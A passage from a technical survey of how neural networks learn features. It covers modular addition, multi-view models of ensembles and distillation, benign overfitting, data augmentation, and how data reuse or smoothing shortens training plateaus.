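One-hot inputs make all frequencies equally strong, so the data don't favour learning any frequency first. Kunin and colleagues change this by representing each number a with a template, a fixed list of p values, shifted cyclically by a places. Given a and b, the network must output the template shifted by a + b places. If the template contains frequency f with coefficient A_f, the utility of a neuron on that frequency is proportional to A_f³, because the coefficient enters once through each of the two inputs and once through the target.

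Their procedure predicts that the network learns the frequencies in decreasing order of A_f. Their lower bound on the wait for each frequency is proportional to 1/A_f³, so halving a coefficient multiplies the bound by eight for neurons of the same starting length. Deflation occurs again here, because a frequency disappears from the remaining error once a group of at least six neurons has fitted it. The derivation assumes that the whole group becomes active at once, although the general procedure activates one neuron at a time.

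They tested this with p = 20, 18 neurons and a template with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the three frequencies in that order, and a numerical run of the procedure closely matched the training curves. According to their formula, the three steps remove 76%, 19% and 5% of the loss. The coefficients were far apart, so the experiment did not test what happens when two are nearly equal.

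With three trained factors, the utility has a local maximum at every frequency in the template, because at order 3 and above a neuron can rest stably on even the weakest feature, as shown earlier. Kunin and colleagues are therefore wrong to state that the only local maxima are at the strongest frequency. A neuron can stay at a weaker frequency if its initial weights happen to favour that frequency enough. The predicted order should still hold when the coefficients differ by a factor of two, since the weaker frequency would need roughly an eightfold head start.

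### An energy function for each neuron

Tian considers a different case, in which the output layer first fits the training labels using the hidden neurons' random responses. The hidden neurons begin to change only afterwards. With no weight decay and enough neurons, the output layer fits the labels exactly, so the hidden neurons receive no gradient. Weight decay leaves a small error, roughly proportional to the decay strength.

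Under some assumptions about the data and the width, the energy function that each neuron climbs, mentioned earlier, is then

E(w) = ½·|Y^T·σ(Xw)|²,

where the rows of X are the inputs and those of Y are the one-hot labels, with the average label subtracted. The energy is high when the neuron's responses correlate strongly with the labels. With σ(z) = z² it has degree 4 in w, so the growth order is 4 where He and colleagues find 3. The extra order arises because the output weights have already adapted to the neuron. They are proportional to its responses, and so to the square of w, and the gradient multiplies them by another factor of w.

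For modular addition with odd p, the features at the energy's local maxima are single frequencies, and Tian proves that all these maxima are equally high. The starting weights therefore determine which maximum a neuron reaches. Once the network has learned some frequencies, the energy changes so that only the missing ones remain as maxima. A random sample of order p·log p of the p² pairs is enough to preserve the single-frequency maxima. In experiments, the smallest training fraction that allowed generalisation closely followed this prediction.

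With unsuitable data, neurons memorise examples instead of learning features, and the activation affects how they do so. Tian considers an extreme case in which all training pairs have the same answer. A neuron with a power activation of order 2 or higher then puts all its weight on the most frequent pair, whereas a ReLU neuron spreads its weight over many pairs. Competition between features is similar, in that neurons blend features at order 1 and select among them at higher orders.

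In all three accounts of modular addition, neurons at first learn independently and each tends towards one frequency. The accounts also largely agree on how a neuron ends up with its frequency, because one-hot inputs are the special case of the template model in which all coefficients are equal. Kunin and colleagues and Tian add that once some neurons have learned a frequency, other neurons stop moving towards it. The experiments with p = 23 cannot test this, because 512 neurons each picking one of 11 frequencies at random would almost certainly cover them all anyway.

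The accounts differ most clearly on whether feature learning needs weight decay. Frequencies emerge without it in the equations of He and colleagues, and the theory of Kunin and colleagues does not need it either. In Tian's theory, weight decay provides the gradient that starts feature learning. His experiments with p = 71 and 40% of the pairs support this, since the network generalised with a small amount of weight decay and failed to without it. These results are compatible if the initial state determines which theory applies. When all weights start small, hidden and output weights can grow together, but when the output layer fits the training data first, something such as weight decay has to keep the error from vanishing.

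## Which features image classifiers learn: redundant cues, noise and shortcuts

In modular addition with one-hot inputs, all frequencies are equally useful, and which one a neuron learns depends on chance. Similarly, a car in a photograph has wheels, headlights and windows, and any one of these is usually enough to recognise it. A network that detects only wheels will classify most photographs of cars correctly and misclassify the few where the wheels are hidden. Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view model, the best-known application of growth under power activations, is based on this observation.

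Useful features also compete with the random detail of individual training images and with cues, such as the grass around cows, that predict the label in the training data but not in general.

### Two features, either of which is enough

In the multi-view model, each class has two features, and either one identifies the class. Most images are "multi-view" and show both features. The rest, a fraction μ, are "single-view" and show one feature at full strength and the other only faintly. In the introductory example, 80% of a class's images show both features, 10% show only the first and 10% only the second, so μ is 20%. Images can also contain weak traces of other classes, as when a headlight looks a little like a cat's eye.

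The activation is the smoothed ReLU from earlier sections, with q = 4 in the main text. It strongly suppresses faint traces of irrelevant features. In the formal version of the model, an image has k² patches for k classes, and each patch may contain traces of wrong features of size up to k^(−1.5). In a rough calculation with 100 classes, 10,000 traces of size 0.001 would add up to 10 in a linear network, compared with about 1 for the correct feature. Their fourth powers add up to only 10^(−8), before constant factors.

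Training then goes as follows:

1. The feature with the higher starting score grows first and, by the comparison lemma, becomes large while the other is still tiny. Suppose that the network learns wheels.
2. The network now correctly classifies all cars with visible wheels, which are 90% of the cars in the example. The remaining error on these images fades, and so does their contribution to the gradient.
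3. Only the 10% of car images with headlights but no wheels still push neurons towards headlights. They are too few to make that feature grow in time, so the network fits them by memorising their noise.
4. The network ends with 100% accuracy on the training images and about 90% on new ones.

The network has room for both features, since two neurons per class, one for each feature, would be enough to classify every image. But once the network has fitted most of the images using the first feature, very little gradient is left for learning the second. In the formal version with 100 classes, the whole training set has only about 250 single-view images, so roughly one image per class shows the missing feature alone.

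Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, when the number of classes is large, the network fits all the training data and has a test error between 0.49μ and 0.51μ. It misclassifies about half of the single-view images, because it did not learn the one clear feature each of them contains.

The choice between the two features is random only if they are similar in strength or the network is narrow. Suppose one feature is twice as strong as the other, as measured by the S defined earlier for image patches. With q = 4, the network then learns the weaker feature only if that feature's largest starting overlap is at least √2 times the stronger one's. This happens about a quarter of the time with ten neurons per class, but only about 1% of the time with 1,000, because the largest of many random overlaps varies little between initialisations. Consistent with this, the theorem for a single network allows up to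 k neurons per class, whereas the general theorem for averaged networks assumes that this number grows only like a power of log k.

### Averaging and distilling networks

An ensemble averages the outputs of several networks trained separately from different random starts. If each network learns one of a class's two features at random, the chance that ten networks all miss a particular feature is 1 in 1,024. The ensemble therefore detects almost every feature, and Allen-Zhu and Li bound its test error by 0.001μ.

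A single network of the original size can also reach the same bound through knowledge distillation, which trains a new network to match the ensemble's outputs instead of the true labels. These outputs also reflect weak traces of other classes. For example, suppose an image of a car contains a faint trace of a cat's eye. An ensemble that has learned both cat features, eyes and ears, might score the image 2 for "car" and 0.1 for "cat", while a network that has learned only the ears would score it 2 and 0. To reproduce the 0.1, the new network has to learn the eye feature too, which training on the true label "car" would not require.

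Self-distillation trains a network to match another single network of the same kind. In the version Allen-Zhu and Li analyse, the first network has already learned one feature per class. The second network started independently, so for about half the classes it has learned the other feature, and the first network learns it by matching the second network's outputs. The share of missing features falls from a half to a quarter, and the proved bound on the error is 0.26μ. This result assumes that a class's two features are almost equally strong.

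They tested these ideas on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The table shows some of the test accuracies. ResNet-34-2 is twice as wide as ResNet-34, and ResNet-28-10 is ten times as wide as the standard 28-layer version. The last row is for a linearised network, which can only reweight the features it has at random initialisation.

| Network | One network | Ten averaged | Trained jointly | Distilled from ten | Self-distilled |
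|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 68.88% | 73.74% | 73.14% |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.01% | 81.48% | 72.99% | 79.23% | 79.07% |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 81.83% (four networks) | 83.81% | 83.56% |
| Linearised ResNet-10-4 | 31.90% (best of ten) | 38.32% | 41.47% | 31.38% | 27.64% |

Joint training treats the ten networks as parts of one large network with a single shared error. The multi-view model explains why this does worse than averaging. Once any part has learned wheels, the shared error on most cars is gone, so there is little left to make any part learn headlights. The model doesn't explain why joint training was worse than a single ResNet-34, or why it was slightly better than a single network for the widest ResNets.

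In the linearised network, by contrast, joint training beats averaging, and distillation brings no gain. The benefit of ensembles in ordinary ResNets therefore seems to depend on training being able to change the features.

The sizes of the gains fit the model less well. In the model, an ensemble removes nearly all the test error, but averaging removed only 18% of ResNet-34's errors, and 16% to 20% across all six ResNets. If ResNet-34's whole gain of 5.2 percentage points came from missing features, μ would be about 10%, and most of the errors would have some other cause. The model also predicts that distillation recovers the ensemble's full gain and self-distillation recovers half of it. Across the six ResNets, distillation recovered 40% to 84% of the gain, and self-distillation 29% to 70%.

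A further check was to average ten distilled networks. Each should already have learned all the features, so averaging the networks should add nothing. For ResNet-34 it added 2.0 points, compared with 5.2 for ordinary networks. Distilled networks are thus more alike than ordinary ones, but they still differ enough for averaging to help.

Allen-Zhu and Li found that averaging gave almost no benefit on synthetic Gaussian-like inputs with labels from various teacher networks, even though the individual networks varied more in accuracy than the ResNets did. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that ensembles just cancel random variation between networks.

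### Do real images have redundant features?

If images contain redundant cues, a network should still be able to classify them without some of its information. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by freezing the lower blocks of a trained ResNet-28-2, which output 64 channels, and training a new upper part on all or some of these channels.

| Input to the new upper part | Single network | Average of eight |
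|---|---|---|
| All 64 channels | 76.12% | 79.63% |
| One eighth of the channels | 69.21% | 78.20% |
| Eight channels, each the average of eight originals | 68.85% | 72.90% |

In the last two rows, both kinds of network receive eight channels and do about equally well alone. Averaging eight networks adds 9 points if they received different channels, but only 4 if they received blended ones. Different channels therefore seem to contain different information that is useful for the same task. A single ResNet-28-10, which is much wider, did less than 2 points worse without seven eighths of the channels.

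The set-up is unclear because the paper describes the frozen blocks in one place as shared by all eight networks and in another as trained from eight different seeds. Different seeds would explain part of the gain from averaging, but that would also be true for the blended channels.

A larger gap is that the channels come from a network that has already learned its features, so the experiment shows only that a trained network's intermediate output is redundant. It doesn't show that each class has a few separate features, each sufficient on its own, or that the starting overlaps decide which of them a new network learns.

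Heatmaps of the image regions that influence a classifier give more direct evidence for the first of these points. Ten separately trained ResNet-34 networks relied on different parts of the same cars. *Towards Understanding Why FixMatch Generalizes Better Than Supervised Learning* (2024) shows similar maps, in which separate parts of a car contribute to its recognition. It uses the multi-view model to analyse FixMatch, a method of learning from partly labelled data. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) applies the model to networks trained on deliberately perturbed images, and treats single-view images as the hard ones to learn. Both papers start from the multi-view assumption, so their theoretical results cannot confirm it.

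### Signal against noise

Memorisation is also a growth process, and we can calculate whether it is faster than learning a feature. *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) does this for images with two patches. One patch contains the signal, a vector of length s that points along the target direction or against it, depending on the label. The other contains Gaussian noise of length about r, which is different for every image and unrelated to the label. The activation is max(0, z)^q with q > 2, and the network is trained by gradient descent on n images.

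Let g be a neuron's response to the signal and h its response to the noise in one particular training image. Every image contains the signal, but only one contains that noise. With constant factors dropped, early training gives

dg/dt = s²·g^(q−1),

dh/dt = (r²/n)·h^(q−1).

If the initial weights have standard deviation σ0, g starts at about σ0·s and h at about σ0·r. By the escape-time formula, the signal needs a time of order 1/(σ0^(q−2)·s^q) to become large, and the noise n/(σ0^(q−2)·r^q). The signal is faster if

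n·(s/r)^q > 1.

With q = 3, 100 images and noise patches twice as long as the signal, the left side is 12.5 and the network learns the signal. If the noise patches are ten times as long as the signal, the left side is 0.1 and the network memorises the images.

Cao and colleagues prove that this condition decides the outcome, up to logarithmic factors. When the left side is large enough, the neurons' responses to the training noise stay near their starting size and the network does well on new images. When it is small enough, the response to the signal stays near its starting size, and the training loss still goes to zero but the test loss stays above a constant. For q = 3, the proof needs a dimension greater than m⁴n⁴, where m is the number of neurons for each label and n is the number of training images. With ten neurons per label and 100 images, that is 10^12, even without the logarithmic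 factors.

A higher power amplifies whichever patch is longer, so it helps the signal only when the signal is longer than the noise. If the noise patches are four times as long as the signal, 100 images are enough for q = 3, since 100/4³ = 100/64 is above 1, but not for q = 4, since 100/4⁴ = 100/256 is below 1.

### The same contest with plain ReLU

Kou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks*, replace the power activation with plain ReLU in nearly the same model. They also flip a small share p of the labels at random, so no classifier can have a test error below p.

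Without the power, a larger initial response doesn't grow faster, and signal and noise both grow from the start. Kou and colleagues prove that the learned response to the signal stays within constant factors of (s/r)² times the sum of the neuron's responses to the memorised noise. The flipped labels push the signal response towards the wrong sign, but the remaining errors on different images stay similar in size, so the more numerous correct labels outweigh them.

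There is still a sharp threshold, and a short estimate shows where it comes from. By the end of training, the neuron's response to each memorised noise patch is of order 1, up to logarithms. The sum over n images is about n, which makes the response to the signal about n·(s/r)². A new image contains new noise, which is almost perpendicular to the memorised patches in d dimensions. Each memorised patch contributes a random amount of about 1/√d, and n of them add up to about √(n/d). The signal is larger than this disturbance if

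n·d·(s/r)⁴ > 1.

Kou and colleagues prove that the test error is close to p when the left side is above some constant, and at least p + 0.1 when it is below another. In a simulation with 20 training images, 100 dimensions, signal length 5 and 10% of labels flipped, the test error fell to 10%, the lowest possible, while the training loss went to zero.

The table compares the two activations. The numbers are calculated without constants or logarithms, for 100 images and 10^12 dimensions so that both theorems can apply.

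| | Power activation, q = 3 | Plain ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Good test error if | n·(s/r)³ > 1 | n·d·(s/r)⁴ > 1 |
| Longest tolerable noise patch | 4.6 times the signal | about 3,200 times the signal |
| Weaker component | stays near its starting size | grows in a fixed ratio to the stronger one |

Plain ReLU thus tolerates far more noise. The theorem of Kou and colleagues only covers noise patches at least √n times as long as the signal. By the condition for power activations, a network with q > 2 would memorise the noise in all of these cases. A ReLU network memorises it too, but also learns enough of the signal, and the memorised noise does little harm in high dimensions.

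The sharp change from good to bad test error therefore doesn't require a power activation, although exclusive selection does, at least in this model, where the output weights are fixed. In the multi-view model, a plain ReLU neuron with fixed output weights would grow towards both wheels and headlights at a steady speed, so a single network would learn both and an ensemble would add little. Yet the ResNets in the CIFAR experiments use plain ReLU and clearly benefit from averaging. If self-reinforcing growth is the reason, the feedback must come from something other than the activation, such as the multiplication of many trained layers.

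### Rare features, shortcuts and data augmentation

Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022), in *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, study a variant of the multi-view model in which features differ in frequency. Each image shows one of K features, all of length 1, plus a noise patch of length r. A feature that appears in a share ρ of the images gets its push from only those images, so it needs a time of order 1/(σ0^(q−2)·ρ) to grow. Memorising an image takes n/(σ0^(q−2)·r^q), as before. The network learns the feature before it memorises the images if

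n·ρ > r^q.

The left side is the number of images that show the feature. Whether the network learns a rare feature therefore depends on how many examples of it there are, not on their share of the data. With q = 3 and noise patches three times as long as the features, a feature needs about 27 examples, again ignoring constants. With q = 4, it needs about 81.

Suppose a data set contains 1,000 photographs of cows, 980 facing right and 20 facing left, and the two orientations count as different features. With a threshold of 27, the network learns the feature for right-facing cows and memorises the other 20 photographs. Adding a mirror image of every photograph gives 1,000 cows facing each way, so the network can learn both features. Adding altered copies of training images is a common practice called data augmentation.

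Shen and colleagues prove both halves of this for q of at least 3. Without augmentation, the network misclassifies about half of the images with rare features, which is no better than guessing, but it gets almost none wrong when augmentation makes all features equally common. Both results apply when the network first fits all its training data. Longer training might still teach it the rare features, although the gradients are small by then. Shen and colleagues also find that a linear model would start to memorise only at a much lower signal-to-noise ratio, which agrees with the comparison between power activations and plain ReLU.

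The same reasoning applies to shortcuts, though Shen and colleagues only sketch a proof. Suppose grass appears in many pictures of cows and in a few pictures of other animals. The two groups of pictures push neurons in opposite directions, so the response to grass grows at a rate proportional to the difference between the two frequencies. It can therefore grow faster than the response to a genuine feature of cows that appears in fewer images.

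To test this, they trained a ResNet to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 photographs. They added the same row of random pixel values to some of the training images, in the upper half of cat images and the lower half of dog images, and to none of the test images. In one condition, the row moved up or down at random by up to two pixels in each pass through the data, while the rest of the image stayed the same.

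This small movement improved test accuracy even when the cats' rows always stayed well above the dogs'. The row still indicated the class perfectly, and a rule such as "upper half means cat" would have worked as well as before, but each exact position became less frequent. Random cropping, which moves the whole image, could help even more, possibly because it also makes rare genuine features more common.

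Another experiment suggests that a feature's position matters even to a convolutional network, although such a network applies the same weights at every position and might be expected to be little affected by a shift of two pixels. Shen and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to find a feature at any of 15 positions. They started from a balanced data set and added examples that all had the feature at the same position. Unless the noise was very strong, the added examples did not improve test accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

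These experiments support the claim that networks favour frequent cues and learn the others poorly. They are weaker evidence about power activations, because both the ResNet and the small network used plain ReLU, and almost any theory in which frequent cues grow faster would predict the same results. Varying the number of examples of a rare feature together with the noise level would be a stronger test, because the exponent q determines how the threshold should move.

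### Watching neurons during training

The evidence so far comes from the accuracy of finished networks. Following individual neurons through training would show more directly whether those with a head start on a feature end up learning it. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) combines a theory of this kind with observations of real networks.

In the paper's theory, each input is a sum of a few out of d possible features, plus noise. The activation is ReLU with a bias, so a neuron responds only if its input exceeds a threshold, which the training procedure raises during the first phase. This cuts off weak responses, roughly as a power does near zero, and lets a neuron select a feature from a very small lead. If there are slightly more neurons than features, every feature has at least one neuron that is certain to learn it. Such a neuron has a squared overlap of at least 2.02·σ0²·log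 d with its feature and at most 2.01·σ0²·log d with every other, a lead of only about 0.25% in the overlap itself. The lead grows while the network's accuracy is still near 50%, and the neuron keeps its feature for the rest of training. The paper compares this to winning a lottery ticket.

They tracked the process in AlexNet, an early convolutional image classifier, as it trained on CIFAR-10, and presented the result as an illustration of neurons winning their tickets. They also found that the weights of most trained neurons in AlexNet and ResNet-34 had little correlation with their initial values, so training had greatly changed the direction of those weights.

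Both observations fit the theory, but they would also fit many others. Researchers don't know the target directions of real photographs in advance, so they have to estimate them from the data or a trained network. A neuron that converges will move towards its final direction under almost any account of training. The theory's riskier prediction is that the initial weights alone should be enough to predict which neuron will learn which feature.

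The same paper explains why winner-take-all is only approximately true. After ordinary training, each successful neuron consists of its own feature plus small traces of all the others. If inputs combine about 27 of 10,000 features, each trace is about 0.003 times as large as the main feature, too small to affect ordinary images. But together the traces form a vector about 0.28 times as long as the main feature. A small change to the input along that vector affects all the traces at once and can change the network's answer. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the trained network is accurate on ordinary inputs but fails on nearly all inputs changed in this way. Training on perturbed inputs makes the network robust, mainly by removing the traces, and leaves the main features almost unchanged.

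*Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations* (2026), by Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, examines selection inside plain ReLU networks in more detail. The researchers generated inputs of 500 numbers each from 30 hidden patterns, added noise, and grouped the patterns into two classes. They then trained a network with one layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons, using the class of each input as the label but never its pattern.

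In the neurons with the most influence on the output, patterns of the same class came to produce increasingly different average inputs to the activation. The average input rose for patterns where it was already large and fell for patterns where it was small, sometimes to the level of the opposite class's patterns. Some neurons ended up separating patterns within a class more strongly than they separated the two classes. Which patterns produced the larger inputs varied between neurons, depending on their random start.

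This resembles the competition between features under power activations, but here the feedback comes from ReLU passing no gradient for examples that leave the neuron inactive. If a pattern's average input to the neuron is zero, noise makes the neuron active on about half of that pattern's examples. The share rises to 84% if the average is one standard deviation above zero and falls to 16% if it is one standard deviation below. A pattern with a higher average therefore has more influence on the neuron's next update. This advantage is limited because the share can't exceed 100%, which may be why the winning patterns dominate without fully excluding the others.

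The timing also differs. Under power activations, features compete during the plateau, before the loss has fallen. Here, the patterns separated at around the sixth pass through the data, when the network already classified most examples correctly. A few difficult examples, which noise made resemble the other class, dominated the loss by then. Peiffer and colleagues argue that these examples push the whole neuron away from their look-alikes, and that the patterns with the fewest active examples can't offset this push. Consistent with this, the effect disappeared when they reduced the noise. It also disappeared without ReLU or with only one hidden neuron. Accuracy was only about 80% in all three cases.

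The explanation for the losing patterns is partly conjecture, and all the experiments used synthetic data and a single hidden layer. But the study shows that a random head start can matter in a network without power activations, and it offers a way to tell the two mechanisms apart in an image classifier. If neurons specialise while the loss is still flat, that would suggest growth of order 3 or higher is the cause, whereas if they specialise only after the network classifies most images correctly, that would suggest the difficult examples are.

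## When reused data, large steps or structured inputs change the exponent

The number of samples needed is of order d^(k−1) when training uses each example once, takes small steps on the plain loss, and has inputs that look the same in every direction. Training in practice often differs. An image classifier, for instance, usually sees each example many times, and images have structure. Some of these differences shorten or remove the plateau, and several also change which feature a neuron learns.

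### Two steps on the same example

For a neuron σ(w·x) trained with the correlation loss on one example x with label y, a gradient step of size ρ adds ρ·y·σ′(z)·x to w, where z = w·x is the neuron's response. This changes the response to the same example by ρ·y·σ′(z)·|x|². Since |x|² is about d, a step size of ρ = c/d changes the response by about c·y·σ′(z), even though w moves only about c/√d.

A second step on this example uses the slope at the new response. Its size is proportional to

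y·σ′(z + c·y·σ′(z)) = y·σ′(z) + c·y²·σ′(z)σ″(z) + (c²/2)·y³·σ′(z)²σ‴(z) + …

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The other terms contain y² and y³, although the loss contains only y. These powers help because they can have a lower information exponent than the label y itself.

The degree-3 Hermite target shows how. With u = v·x and y = He₃(u), the square is

He₃(u)² = He₆(u) + 9He₄(u) + 18He₂(u) + 6,

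which has a degree-2 part, so its exponent is 2. Intuitively, the label is very large or very negative only when u is far from zero, so examples with a large y² tend to be stretched along v. The cube does even better. Its average product with u is 324, so it has a degree-1 part and its exponent is 1.

If teacher and neuron both use the normalised polynomial h₃, we can work out the average push along v in the second step. For small m it is

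3m² + 36c·m + 81c².

The table gives the three terms at m = 0.01, the typical start in 10,000 dimensions.

| c | From y: 3m² | From y²: 36c·m | From y³: 81c² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0003 | 0.0036 | 0.0081 |
| 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.036 | 0.81 |

With c = 0.1, the push is nearly 3,000 times as strong as the ordinary one and hardly depends on m. The growth order has dropped from 3 to 1, so there is no long plateau.

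### The generative exponent

The generative exponent of a target is the lowest information exponent obtainable by applying a function to the label. It is 1 for He₃ and 2 for He₄. Because He₄ is even, it gives the same label at u and −u, so no function of the label can correlate with an odd polynomial. This rules out an exponent of 1, but the square of He₄ has a degree-2 part, so 2 is attainable.

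*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* proves that these two cases are typical. For every polynomial target, raising the label to some power gives an exponent of at most 2, or of 1 if the target is not even. The power needed doesn't depend on d.

Transforming the label doesn't always lower the exponent. If y can only be 1 or −1, every function of y has the form A + B·y, which has the same exponent as y. The sign of a product of three input coordinates, called a sparse parity, therefore keeps its exponent of 3.

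### What reuse achieves

*Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) analyses the two-step procedure with a first step of order 1/d. It proves that a neuron reaches a sizeable overlap after order d examples if a polynomial function of the label has exponent 1, and after order d(log d)² if the lowest such exponent is 2. These two cases cover all polynomial targets. For He₄ in 10,000 dimensions, the number of examples falls from 10¹² to just under a million, ignoring constants. The guarantee applies to about half of all random starts, so a few neurons are enough for at least one to succeed.

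*Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials* proves that a whole network reaches low error on new data with about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. The constant factor in this number grows exponentially with the degree of the target.

In that proof, the overlap lost to rescaling is proportional to η², so smaller steps help as long as growth is proportional to η. But if both steps on an example have size η and the useful term contains y^I, growth is proportional to η^I, and smaller steps no longer help when I is 2 or more. The paper's procedure therefore keeps the steps fairly large and, after each pair of steps, moves the weights part of the way back to where they were before the pair.

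In simulations with ReLU neurons, Arnaboldi and colleagues found that two-step training learned He₃ in time of order d and He₄ in time of order d log d, as predicted, and that ordinary SGD was far slower. The He₃ comparison may overstate the benefit of reusing data, since a ReLU neuron without a bias cannot learn He₃ by ordinary SGD.

The other paper's simulation is closer to normal practice. It trained 1,024 ReLU neurons on He₃ for 16,384 steps, using the same batch throughout, and reached a low error once the batch size was roughly proportional to d. Even with more than order d² examples, online SGD did not reach a modest overlap. The theorem assumes two consecutive steps per example, so it doesn't cover this kind of training.

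Arnaboldi and colleagues expect the same effect when the two uses of an example are a whole pass through the data apart. A rough estimate supports this. Gaussian inputs are nearly perpendicular, so training on n other examples in between changes the neuron's response to the repeated example by a random amount, about √(n/d) times as large as the change from its first use. With n = d, the two changes are about the same size, so the response is noisier but still carries information about the label.

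### How reuse changes the order of learning

Reusing data can lower the exponent. Arnaboldi and colleagues trained networks on x₁ + He₃(x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are two input coordinates. Ordinary SGD learns the first direction after order d examples but needs order d² for the second. With reuse, order d examples are enough for both.

Reusing data can also change which feature the network learns first. In the target He₄(x₁) + sign(x₁x₂x₃), the sign term has information exponent 3 and the He₄ term has 4. Ordinary SGD would have to start from the sign term, which treats the three directions alike. With reuse, the network first finds x₁ through the square of the label. This makes the sign term easier to learn, and the network picks up x₂ and x₃ in a second stage. In the simulation, each stage took on the order of d log d steps.

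The competition between features of the same degree also changes. Suppose the teacher is a sum of terms a_i·h₃(v_i·x) with perpendicular directions v_i. The part of the push that comes from y³ is then proportional to a_i³ along each v_i, regardless of the neuron's starting overlaps. If there are two features, with strengths 2 and 1, the neuron first moves towards a blend of their directions in the ratio 8 to 1, almost regardless of which it started closer to. Once the overlaps are sizeable, the ordinary push may still draw the neuron towards one of the two.

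### The first step has to be large enough

All of this depends on c, which sets the size of the first step. *From Information to Generative Exponent* proves that the number of examples needed scales differently once the first step is large enough. For He₃, it stays at d² as long as c is below about 1/√d. Above this threshold, it falls as d/c², up to logarithms, and reaches d when c is of order 1. In 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, that means 10⁸ examples for c = 0.01, 10⁶ for c = 0.1 and 10⁴ for c = 1.

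This may resolve a puzzle in the paper. Gradient flow on a fixed data set uses every example at every moment, yet the best guarantees for it still depend on the information exponent. In gradient flow c is zero, so the higher powers of the label never appear. But the guarantees are only upper bounds, so they don't prove that gradient flow needs that many examples.

The paper also shows that a neuron can pick up a power of the label without updating w twice. Its "alternating SGD" first updates the output weight a on an example, which adds η·y·σ(z) to it, and then updates w on the same example with the new output weight. The push on w becomes

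a·y·σ′(z) + η·y²·σ(z)σ′(z).

It now contains the square of the label, which is enough to lower the exponent of He₃ to 2. In a simulation with He₃ and d = 50, the number of examples needed was constant up to a critical value of η and then fell as 1/η², as the theory predicts. At d = 50, d² is only 50 times as large as d, which leaves a narrow range in which to observe the second regime. In deeper networks, updating the layers one after another from the output down produces higher powers of the label, up to the number of layers.

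### Averaging the loss over shifted weights

Damian and colleagues shorten the plateau without reusing examples. They replace the loss at w with its average over the weight vectors (w + λz)/√(1 + λ²), where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to w.

For k = 3, write ζ for z·v, which is typically about 1/√d in size. The shifted vector's overlap with v is (m + λζ)/√(1 + λ²). Since ζ and ζ³ average to zero and ζ² averages to about 1/d, the average of the cubed overlap is

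(m³ + 3m·λ²/d)/(1 + λ²)^(3/2).

Its slope is proportional to m² + λ²/d, where m is the overlap. With d = 10,000 and λ = 10, m² is 0.0001 at a typical start and λ²/d is 0.01. The slope is therefore almost constant while the overlap is below about λ/√d.

Averaging also shrinks the gradient, but it weakens the noise much more than the push towards v. In this example, the push falls about tenfold and the noise roughly a thousandfold. This happens because the shifted vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their responses to any single example mostly cancel, while their average push towards v does not.

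The advantage lasts until m reaches about λ/√d, or 0.1 in the example. The neuron then needs about as many samples as if it had started at that value. As shown earlier, a neuron starting at m0 needs on the order of d/m0^(2(k−2)) samples. The noise stops shrinking once λ exceeds about d^(1/4), so the best effective start is m0 = d^(−1/4), which gives a count of d^(k/2). For k = 3 and d = 10,000, that is 10⁶ samples instead of 10⁸.

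When λ = 10, the shifted vectors are 84 degrees away from w, so this averaging reaches well beyond the small neighbourhood suggested by its usual name, "smoothing".

Damian and colleagues tested the exponent by varying the dimension d from 256 to 8,192. The number of samples grew as d to the power 1.5, 2.1 and 2.5 for k = 3, 4 and 5, so the exponents were close to k/2.

Smoothing should also make the neuron more likely to learn a strong feature. With several features and k = 3, the constant part of the push along v_i is proportional to a_i and doesn't depend on m_i. The neuron therefore first moves towards a blend of the features weighted by strength, and the random differences it started with matter less. By the time growth of order 3 dominates, the strongest feature will usually have the highest score.

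A heuristic argument also gives d^(k/2) samples as the minimum for methods that use labels only through their correlation with functions of the input. Reusing data gets below this limit because it brings in powers of the label. Damian and colleagues conjecture that ordinary minibatch SGD on a fixed data set can reach d^(k/2) without explicit smoothing, if the step size and batch size are right. The noise in SGD makes the weights wander around a point, which has an averaging effect similar to smoothing.

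### Uneven and non-Gaussian inputs

If the inputs vary more along v than along other directions, w·x correlates more strongly with v·x than it would if they varied equally in all directions. With variance 1 + κ along v and 1 elsewhere, the correlation is about m·√(1 + κ) while m is small. For κ = 99 and d = 10,000, a typical neuron starts with a correlation of 0.1 instead of 0.01.

The neuron benefits only if nothing pulls it back to the equator. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues removed that pull by dividing w·x by its standard deviation. With the effective starting overlap as m0, we can then roughly estimate the sample count d/m0^(2(k−2)) as 10⁶ for k = 3 instead of 10⁸, assuming the gradient noise stays the same. A fixed κ reduces the sample count only by a constant factor of (1 + κ)^(k−2). To lower the exponent, κ has to grow with d, and a κ of order √d would give d^(k/2) again.

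By the same estimate, variance also affects which feature wins, because it raises the score a·m^(k−2) by a factor of (1 + κ)^((k−2)/2). For k = 4 and equal starting overlaps, a feature whose direction has 100 times the variance can compete with one 100 times as strong.

Non-Gaussian inputs can remove the plateau altogether. Suppose every input coordinate is 1 or −1 at random, and the target direction is the first coordinate axis. Then x₁³ = x₁, so

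He₃(x₁) = x₁³ − 3x₁ = −2x₁.

The target is simply linear, and any neuron whose activation has a linear part can learn it with growth order 1.

If v is instead spread evenly over all d coordinates, v·x is a sum of many small independent terms, so it is nearly Gaussian. The linear part of the label shrinks from −2 to −2/d, or −0.0002 in 10,000 dimensions. Its size is comparable to m² at a random start, 0.0001, so it can disturb a neuron near the equator, but it soon stops mattering as m grows. With inputs like these, a network can learn a feature on a single coordinate long before an equally strong feature spread over many.

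The growth condition that Bruna and colleagues use for non-Gaussian inputs allows for such disturbances because it applies only when the overlap is above b/√d, for some constant b. Their theorem requires a neuron whose initial overlap is at least five times this threshold. The chance of such a start doesn't shrink with d, so a fixed number of random starts is enough to find one.

### Features at several scales

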